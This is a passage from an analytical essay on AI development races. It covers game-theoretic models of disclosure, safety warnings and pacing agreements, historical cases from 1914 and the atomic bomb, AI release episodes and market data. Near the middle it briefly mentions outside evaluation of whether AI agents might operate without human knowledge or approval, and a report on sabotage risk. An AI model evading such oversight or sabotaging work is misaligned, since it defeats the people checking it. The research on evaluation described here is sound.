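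The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety matters too, for example because both developers release their systems, the risk rises in all three conditions. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care. With full enmity and equal responsibility, safety in the unknown condition can fall by half.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as a historical case of private capabilities. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proving their claims, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information might have prevented the race. But learning in 1961 that it was far ahead didn't slow the United States down, and it had more than 1,000 missiles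 by 1965.

### Which results would developers reveal?

Developers usually decide what to publish, and may choose what they publish to influence a rival. Ding cites a 2026 paper by Kocourek and Kováč on when news of progress discourages a rival from continuing. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek 2021) analyses an earlier version of the model, in which two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm chooses how hard to work, and can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without giving away the technology.

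When progress is public, Kocourek's equations imply the following levels of effort for a prize of 1, a cost parameter of 1 and no discounting.

| Firm's own progress | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| One breakthrough | 0.38 | 0.67 |

News of a breakthrough discourages a rival that hasn't made one but encourages a rival that has. A firm therefore reveals its breakthrough at once only if research is hard enough that the rival probably hasn't made one and won't soon. If research is easy, neither firm reveals anything. If the difficulty is intermediate, each firm wants a breakthrough to be revealed but prefers that the other reveal first. Once one firm has revealed a breakthrough, the other keeps its own progress secret.

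Under voluntary disclosure, developers would therefore tend to reveal wide gaps and conceal close races. This bias is useful if developers become reckless when they learn that a race is close, and requiring everyone to publish would remove it. Kocourek finds that the firms themselves do better when disclosure is voluntary than when it is compulsory or impossible. However, the model covers research effort, not safety. A discouraged firm might use the extra time for testing, or it might cut its safety work along with everything else.

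In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing intermediate discoveries. Developers that expect the winner to take most of the market may be the least willing to share their results.

### Warnings that also reveal progress

A developer may also publish a result to get help with a danger, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In Ding's model, laboratory A has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If A publishes a warning, outside defenders can reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt both A and its rival, B. The warning contains nothing about A's progress, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so B may infer that A is ahead and start its next round of research sooner.

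In Ding's numerical example, speeding up is worth 10 to B if A is advanced and nothing otherwise. It also reduces B's payoff by 3, and by another 3 through added accident risk when the danger is real. After a warning, B therefore speeds up only if it thinks A is at least 60% likely to be advanced. Among laboratories with such evidence, 70% are advanced, so a randomly chosen finding would be enough to make B speed up.

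But A decides whether to publish. If B speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3, because it has a valuable lead to protect, and any other laboratory loses 1. Each laboratory also has a private cost of reporting, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. Suppose the benefit of reporting is 4. If B always sped up after a warning, an advanced laboratory would report only if its cost was below 1, and any other laboratory only if its cost was below 3. Only about 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, too few to make speeding up worthwhile for B. In equilibrium, B speeds up after about 61% of warnings, and 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories.

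The benefit of 4 consists of 0.75 from the reduction in A's own accident risk and 3.25 from an outside subsidy. The table shows the effect of changing the subsidy and of adding a confidential channel that B can't see. The reporting rates are for laboratories that have evidence of a danger.

| Subsidy for reporting | Advanced laboratories that report | Other laboratories that report | Chance that B speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
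|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel | 31% | 33% | 8% | −0.159 |

A subsidy produces more warnings, but it also makes B more likely to respond to each one by speeding up. A small subsidy reduces accidents and a large one increases them. The share of public warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at about 60% throughout, so a regulator who checked only the number and quality of warnings wouldn't notice that the race had sped up. Bobtcheff and colleagues also favour a moderate subsidy, but because it leads firms in their preemption race to adopt different disclosure policies.

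The confidential channel helps even though a confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning and reduces accident risk by 2 percentage points instead of 3. The channel lets advanced laboratories report without alerting B, so they would switch to confidential reports if B often responded to public warnings. This gives B less reason to respond, and more laboratories of both kinds report as a result.

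Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in this model, because a laboratory that shares in the harm wouldn't publish a warning if it expected B's response to add more danger than the defenders removed. This may not hold if the accident would mostly hurt outsiders. Ding chose the numbers for illustration. The changes in risk are small because only a fifth of projects find a danger and most of those don't report it.

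B speeds up here because it learns that it is probably behind and could still catch up, not because it is overconfident. If A's lead were too large for B to close, the same news would discourage B, as it does in Kocourek's race.

### Warnings that rivals don't believe

Ding assumes B accepts that the danger is real. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, considers rivals who suspect each other of exaggerating. Two laboratories each have a private early warning system, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory might gain from its rival's caution, so the rival may see an alarming result as an attempt to manipulate it.

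Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that a fault exists. A test raises an alarm 60% of the time if the fault exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If A chose the test in advance and it raised an alarm, B should put the chance of a fault at 72%. But if A could have run ten independent tests and shown only the worst result, at least one alarm would be likely even without a fault, so B should put the chance at only about 40%. A complete record of the tests would therefore be more persuasive than the worst result alone.

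In the ICML model, warnings are most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. The rivals' systems may also be most similar at that point, so the conditions that make a warning believable could also produce the close race that Emery-Xu and colleagues warn about. In the model's "hysteresis trap", laboratories afraid of losing their place demand so much evidence before acting that even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action.

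A visible accident would be harder to dismiss as manipulation than shared evaluation results, but it might not slow a race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that in a winner-take-all race, a limited disaster would change little unless it led to new liability rules or to the sides sharing the prize. If each side thinks its own system is safer, the accident would even speed up deployment, because the more such a side fears a disaster, the smaller the prize it needs to deploy.

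Shared safety tests would work better than a warning here. In the earlier example of this belief, suppose the tests convinced both sides that each system had an 80% chance of being safe. Neither side could then expect to reduce the danger by deploying first, and the smallest prize for which either would deploy would return to 12.5, however large the loss. Disclosure would delay deployment, as the causal claim predicts, by resolving the incompatible beliefs that had brought it forward. But those beliefs are about whose system is safer, not about who will win.

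### Agreeing on a pace

Developers who agree about the danger and know who is ahead may still worry that a rival will secretly speed up. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to develop new capabilities more slowly so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several competitors soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when two profit-seeking firms could slow down without government intervention.

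In the model, safety research advances more slowly than the firms' top speed, and danger begins only when a firm's capability exceeds what the research can handle. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means staying exactly at this limit. A firm can also pause and later resume, so it can threaten to race if its rival cheats. But if a firm pauses after crossing the limit, its existing capabilities remain dangerous until safety research catches up.

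Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, safety research advances at half of full speed, and crossing the limit creates a constant rate of disaster. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, each firm prefers to race whatever the other does, so joint pacing can't last. Between 0.5 and 1, joint racing and joint pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, a firm would rather pace for a while even if its rival always raced, so permanent racing isn't an equilibrium.

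These results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. If a firm's internal capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, it can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't close by racing later. The table applies the paper's formula to the same example, with future profits discounted at a rate of 3.

| Rate of disaster beyond the limit | Longest lag at which pacing can last | Extra profit a cheating firm could be earning when caught |
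|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | n/a |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 1 or more | Any | n/a |

The last column compares the firm's profit with what it would have earned by pacing. At a disaster rate of 0.75, pacing breaks down if a firm can cheat long enough to raise its profit by more than 30% before its rival notices. The firms can tolerate a longer delay in detecting cheating when the race is more dangerous.

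Revealing internal progress before deployment lets each firm detect the other's cheating sooner, so it can make restraint possible when the danger is moderate. It doesn't help when the firms consider the danger too small to slow down for. The firms in this model know they start level, so the delay in detection hides only cheating. Either firm can be tempted to cheat without overestimating its chances of winning.

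Better monitoring can also weaken restraint if stopping is permanent. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm would rather stop second. When a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting for confirmation. If the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and restore it only once detection becomes even faster.

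### What outside evaluators can see

The models call for different information. An outside evaluator might have to check the developers' rank, the reality of a hazard, or their speed.

| | Evidence needed | Possible harm from publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The same tests of both developers' best internal systems | Developers that learn they are close may cut safety |
| Hazard | The full test record, including results the developer might leave out | A rival may infer progress and speed up |
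| Speed | Repeated measurements of internal progress | Rivals may learn who is ahead, or how to go faster |

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is an independent evaluator that has had some of this access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR could use the most capable internal models at all four companies and learn how the companies were using them.

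An evaluator with that access could in principle rank the companies, but METR was studying whether their agents might operate without human knowledge or approval. The assessment covered only four weeks, ending on 16 March, and METR published it on 19 May. A company that relied on the published report to catch a cheating rival would have waited at least nine weeks.

Outside review of a hazard is easier to arrange because it involves only one company. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator with that access can check evidence that rivals never see, much like a recipient in Ding's confidential channel.

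Speed has been harder to assess. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on AI that automates AI research, which could greatly accelerate development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this section relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey about model use. Anthropic had shared some of that evidence with METR through other work. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

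METR has since published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which covers one company. An agreement on pace would need comparable assessments of every company that joined it.

The evaluator could tell each company only whether the other had exceeded the agreed speed, without revealing the other's scores, methods or exact position. The companies would first have to agree on how to measure speed, and the evaluator would have to check often enough to keep the lag short. Each company would also need to trust that the other hadn't hidden its fastest work from the evaluator.

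## Evidence from past crises and from AI releases

An observer cannot tell from an early release alone whether the developer acted because it expected to win or because it expected to lose. That requires knowing what each developer privately believed about its rank and how its plans changed when that belief changed.

### How to tell the explanations apart

At least two explanations for haste compete with mutual optimism. One is fear of falling behind, where a side hurries because it thinks it is losing or soon will be. The other is first-mover advantage, where releasing first brings customers or prestige regardless of whose system is better, so the release date doesn't depend on who each side thinks is ahead.

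Suppose Developer A plans to release on 1 March and learns in early February that B's system is weaker than A had thought. If A was hurrying out of confidence, it now has more reason to hurry. If it was hurrying out of fear, it can spend more time testing. If it only wanted to release first, it keeps its date unless the news changes when it expects B to release.

| | Mutual optimism | Fear of falling behind | First-mover gain |
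|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates | Both sides expect to do well, and they can't both be right | The side that hurries thinks it is behind or soon will be | Could be anything |
| A learns that B is weaker | A releases sooner | A takes longer | A keeps its date |
| A learns that B is stronger | A takes longer | A releases sooner | A keeps its date |

Developers' private estimates of who is ahead need to cover more than one date, because a developer may think it is ahead today and expect to be behind by the summer. In that case, both confidence and fear would give it a reason to deploy now. A test for mutual optimism also needs records from both sides, since one developer can be confident while the other agrees that it is behind.

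### July 1914

On 30 July 1914, Russia ordered general mobilisation of its army, which was certain to trigger a European war. In *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, Debs (2020) notes that Russia's French allies and its German enemies both celebrated. The German reaction is puzzling if leaders reason carefully, because if Russia would choose war only when it had good reason to expect victory, its decision should have made Germany less confident of winning.

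Debs's solution is that a state can attack either because it has favourable information about the balance of power or because it has high resolve, meaning that it prefers to fight even though it will probably lose. Its enemy can't tell which, and so needn't lose much confidence.

For example, suppose that, as in the dice game, a race happens only if both developers agree to it. The prize is 100, restraint gives each developer 50, and racing reduces each developer's payoff by 5. Each system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system beats a weak one 90% of the time, and equal systems have even odds. Half of all developers, whatever their test results, also gain 40 from taking part, perhaps because their investors insist on a launch. These resolved developers always agree to race, while the others agree only if their systems are strong.

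A's rival, B, then agrees to race in three cases out of four, and in a third of those its system is weak. So if A's system is strong, A puts its chance of winning at about 63% and prefers to race. If both systems are strong, both developers make this estimate, and the two add up to about 127%. Without the extra motive, B would agree only if its system was strong, so A's estimate would fall to 50% and A would refuse.

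This example is consistent with Fey and Ramsay's theorem, which assumes that both sides know the contest is wasteful, but it shows that the theorem applies less widely, because the contest isn't wasteful for a resolved developer. Strong developers can stay confident after seeing that a rival is ready to race, and be right on average, because some of the rivals who agree to race are weak and lose.

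The events of 1914 fit Debs's mechanism better than they fit mutual optimism about winning. In Debs's account, Russian officials arguably lacked confidence in victory but preferred war because of their high resolve. If Germany was confident and Russia doubtful, their estimates may not have contradicted each other. France and Germany are a more promising example of mutual optimism, but Debs argues that their leaders celebrated because they thought the enemy's decision justified their own offensive plans. They could have welcomed that justification without expecting an easy victory.

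There is also evidence of fear. In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany's chances would then be worse. This is another example of a fading lead, since Germany was more hopeful about a war in 1914 than about one in 1917. Better news about its strength would have encouraged Germany to fight if the news concerned 1914, but to wait if it concerned 1917.

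*Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) argues that Europeans also overestimated the advantages of attacking. It says they largely overlooked the lessons of four earlier wars, from the American Civil War to the Russo-Japanese War, which had shown how much new technology helped the defender, and embraced myths that hid the obstacles an attacker would face.

A shared belief in the advantage of going first can be mistaken for mutual optimism. Suppose two governments agree that whoever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning, and each general staff writes a memo telling its government that it has a 70% chance if it attacks now. The two figures add up to 140%, but they are consistent because each assumes that a different side attacks first. A historian who found both memos and overlooked this would wrongly conclude that the two sides disagreed about their strength. The same mistake is easy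 to make with two companies that each expect to win the market if they launch first.

The order of the mobilisations can also be interpreted in more than one way. In a forum published by H-Diplo/ISSF (2017), Marc Trachtenberg argues that earlier historians underestimated how much Germany was reacting to Russia's moves, and that Russian and French duplicity showed that both countries were aware of the risks they were taking. Germany could have reacted because it feared being second or, as Debs suggests, because it had found a justification. Awareness of the risks fits poorly with the view that all the leaders expected an easy win, but we would expect it from a state that had decided to fight anyway.

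### The atomic bomb

The race for the atomic bomb is a simpler case, because historians know much about what both sides believed. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Many scientists who later joined the American project were refugees who believed Germany had a head start.

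In 1942, German officials concluded that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and kept the work at research scale. The German physicists nevertheless believed, wrongly, that they led the world. In August 1945, British officers secretly recorded ten interned German scientists hearing the news of Hiroshima, which several at first refused to believe.

The Americans rushed to build an atomic bomb because they thought they were behind, while the Germans thought they were ahead and didn't hurry. This is what we would expect if fear of losing drove the pace, and the opposite of what we would expect if optimism did. The two sides' beliefs were also compatible. If the Americans had put their chance of being first at 0.4 and the Germans had put theirs at 0.6, the estimates would have added up to 1, and both sides would have overestimated Germany's chances. Confidence was only one reason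 for the slower German effort, as Germany was also short of resources and expected the war to end before a bomb could be built.

Fear of a German bomb explains the start of the American project much better than it explains the bomb's use. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because of the German threat, left at the end of that year, but almost nobody else did. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July and dropped a uranium bomb of a different, untested design on Hiroshima three weeks later.

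By then no rival was close to a bomb, so neither mutual optimism nor fear of a German lead can explain the date. The war with Japan was a separate reason for haste. A developer might likewise start a crash programme because it fears a rival, then release the result for reasons unrelated to that rival.

### Four episodes from 2025 and 2026

**OpenAI's "code red".** Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many public benchmarks. In early December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He moved people onto improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

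This looks like fear of falling behind, since OpenAI had just lost ground on public tests and responded by concentrating on its main product. It is less clear how much this hurried the release. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned GPT-5.2 for later in December and brought it forward under competitive pressure. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for its timing. Even if The Verge was right, the release moved by weeks at most. Most of the development must have come before Gemini 3 appeared, so Gemini 3's success can have affected only the last stage of work, when a company also does much of its final testing.

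Anthropic had very strong private results with Claude Mythos Preview but held back. On 7 April 2026, it announced the flaws the model had found, restricted access to the model, and began Project Glasswing, which helps defenders patch affected systems. According to Ding, Anthropic privately gave details of unpatched flaws to those who could fix them, and published summaries of the model's benchmark results alongside the warning. Competitors therefore didn't have to infer from the warning alone that the model was advanced.

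Anthropic restricted the model after these results, whereas a simple version of the optimism explanation predicts a quick general release. The confident teams in *Racing to the Precipice* similarly take more care. But we can't tell from this episode whether Anthropic was cautious because it was confident about its rank or because it was concerned about safety, since the same tests gave it reason for both. A developer that thought it was in third place might also restrict a model that could break into other people's computers.

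OpenAI's reaction is harder still to interpret. In an interview, Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". If he meant it, OpenAI learned less from the warning than a rival that trusted Anthropic would have. But he had reason to belittle a competitor's success whatever he privately thought. OpenAI also expanded a programme, running since February, that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. Expanding an existing programme of restricted access is a weak example of early deployment, and Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

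**The Navier–Stokes problem.** The evidence that a company responded to a rival is better in this case. The problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. Ding reports that OpenAI says it launched a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

A rumour of progress elsewhere made OpenAI move faster. This counts against optimism as the cause, because the rumour should have lowered OpenAI's estimate of its chance of being first. Fear of losing credit is the most obvious explanation, though the rumour also gave OpenAI a reason to expect success. If someone else had made a breakthrough, the problem was probably solvable with current methods. A company with no fear of its rival might have started for that reason alone. The episode also concerns the start of research rather than deployment,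 and a wrong proof doesn't endanger the public as an untested model might.

**Anthropic's delay.** In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model and paused releases, two months after its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. Fear of falling behind would have pushed Anthropic to keep going, unless it expected its rivals to slow down too. Anthropic may have felt secure enough to wait, or it may have become more worried about the danger, and the decision fits both explanations equally well. Telling them apart would require Anthropic's private estimates of its lead from before and after the decision.

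None of these four cases offers evidence that both rivals privately expected to win and released early for that reason. The two cases of haste, the code red and the Navier–Stokes effort, followed news that a rival was doing well. This is some support for fear as the cause, but four well-known episodes aren't a representative sample.

### What sales data show about timing

Market data cover many more releases. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies and can switch between them by changing one line of text. The median frontier model (roughly, a model in the top tenth for capability when it was released) lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer models from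 rival companies took about four fifths of the share that frontier models lost in their first year.

By the paper's estimates, a typical frontier model loses market share at a rate of 2.78 log points a year if its rivals keep improving, or about 0.7 in three months. Since e^−0.7 is about 0.5, a company that spent three months testing a finished model, without making it more capable, would launch it with roughly half the share it could have had. A company with 27% of the market that released nothing for three months would lose about 40% of its share. A leader thus loses a somewhat smaller fraction of its share than a small competitor does, but both have a strong reason to move quickly, whatever they believe about their rank.

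The pressure varies with what customers use the models for. A frontier model's share of use halves in about nine weeks in programming and 29 weeks in role-play, and doesn't measurably decline in translation. Revenue falls less than share because the market has grown so fast. Among frontier models still on sale after a year, median revenue had fallen by only about 8% since the launch period. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models, and its figures leave out AI companies' own consumer products and large businesses with negotiated contracts.

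Among these customers, small differences in capability cause large shifts in market share. If three equal companies each have 27% of the market, one company's share rises to 46% if it moves ahead by 0.3 standard deviations of capability and drops to 14% if it falls behind by the same amount. The race for these customers is therefore quite decisive, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, learning that a race is close harms safety most when the race is decisive.

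After a release that moved a developer well ahead of the average of the five leading developers, its lead also shrank over time, by about a third in six months and three fifths in a year, though these estimates are imprecise. Confidence speeds up deployment when a developer expects its lead to disappear before testing ends. The figures suggest that a typical lead would outlast three months of testing, but these developers could keep releasing new models, and one that paused to test might lose its lead sooner.

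Zhang and colleagues also measured the time between releases. Anthropic earned the most revenue on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks. It released eight of the 30 frontier models in the main sample, and the median of those eight came a week after a rival's frontier release.

Rivals released 22 frontier models over the period, or about one every five weeks. If Anthropic had ignored them, the typical gap would have been between three and four weeks rather than one. Eight releases are too few to rule out coincidence, and a common cause, such as new chips reaching several companies at once, could also bunch releases together. No company can train a frontier model in a week, so at most Anthropic chose when to release models that were almost ready. The dates alone don't show whether it shortened any tests to do so.

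In the paper's model of the release decision, releases are closely spaced even though the developers have no difference of opinion. Two equal developers decide each month whether to pay a fixed cost and release a model at the current research frontier. Each knows how old both current models are, and neither has private test results. The table gives the number of releases per developer per year when the developers compete, when they maximise their joint profit, and when a planner also counts the benefit to customers.

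| Cost of a release, as a share of annual market revenue | Joint profit | Competition | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4 |

The competing developers never release in the same month. At the two lower costs, each typically releases one or two months after the other, and the lead keeps switching between them. At costs between 1% and 3%, the model has no stable pattern of this kind.

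In the paper's model, competing developers release earlier than they would if they maximized their joint profit, mainly because each gains by taking customers from the other. This happens even if neither overrates its chances. But they release less often than a planner would choose, because customers gain more from new models than the developers can charge for. The planner counts profits and customers' benefits but not accidents. If each hurried release also carried a risk to the public, the planner would want fewer releases, and competing developers could then be releasing too often. The paper doesn't estimate that risk, so its results can't settle whether real releases come too early for society.

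### What the record leaves out

Almost all the evidence about AI companies comes from their actions and what they chose to make public, neither of which is a good guide to what they privately expected. Debs observes that leaders have a political reason to say the balance of power favours them, because this protects their honour and motivates their troops. Their enemies therefore have reason to discount such statements. Similarly, claiming to have the best model helps a company attract customers, staff and investors. Warning that a rival is about to catch up may also help it win government support.

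Cases without a hurried release are even harder to study. If two developers were both sure of winning and both finished their tests, outsiders would have noticed nothing unusual. Suppose both rivals were optimistic in six of ten hurried releases. That would support the causal claim only if mutual optimism were less common in cases where everyone finished testing. The laboratory experiments on falling behind avoid this problem by recording every choice, including the cautious ones, but they didn't record what players expected.

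An outside evaluator could collect better evidence. Before each major release, it could ask every company for a sealed estimate of its rank now and in three months, along with its planned release date and the tests it still meant to run. When one company later announced a strong result, the evaluator could see which others moved their release dates, in which direction, and whether they had thought they were ahead. Companies would have less reason to exaggerate in a sealed estimate than in a press release, although employees might still tell the evaluator what they wanted their managers to believe.

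### Governments and the value of being first

Governments may race for reasons that have little to do with sales. The usual fear is that the first state to build AGI could dominate all the others. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let that state dominate one with nuclear weapons. This argument concerns how much the winner would gain and leaves open who would win.

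To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, the winner of the race would need either to destroy all of its opponent's weapons in a single strike or to build a nearly perfect defence. A successful strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, and no one could rehearse the whole operation. Even a very intelligent system would have no real data for estimating its chance of success. The opponent could also make this harder with decoys, random movements and offline control systems.

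A perfect missile defence would face similar problems, and an opponent could get around it by smuggling small weapons into the country or delivering them under the sea. Fearon accepts that AGI might help detect such attempts, but doubts it could ever guarantee success.

Nuclear weapons already make North Korea very hard to invade, even though its population is less than half of South Korea's and 7% of that of the United States, and its economy is tiny by comparison. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win the auction even if it is weaker. Resolve then matters as well as strength, as in Debs's account of 1914, and a lead in AI is a less reliable predictor of which side would prevail.

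If Fearon is right, states have much less to gain from a race, even if both are overconfident. Suppose two states have benefits worth 100 between them, but 90 of these are secure whoever builds AGI first. They can split the remaining 10 equally or race for it, losing 5 each by racing. If they estimate their chances of winning at 0.7 and 0.6, they expect 2 and 1 from racing, compared with 5 each from restraint. Neither wants to race, even though their estimates add up to 1.3. If the whole 100 were at stake, both would race.

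Fearon allows that being first might help a state seize disputed territory that matters less to its opponent than survival. A sudden ability to disable an enemy's military communications could also greatly strengthen a conventional attack for a time. Fearon expects both advantages to shrink as others respond. New ideas would also take time to become working weapons, because factories and armies have to change first.

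Fearon's conclusion also restrains governments only if they accept it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A government might attack first if it thought its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it, as Brundage also warns. Because that government would be acting on fear, evidence that it was losing the race would make it more dangerous. Two governments could also overrate the prize, and comparing their test results would not correct that shared mistake.

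Fearon worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or spread distrust through better propaganda. A hurried release by any state could add to that danger. The United States and China might therefore share an interest in limiting the spread of such capabilities, although Fearon expects this to be extremely difficult because the same systems have so many valuable civilian uses.
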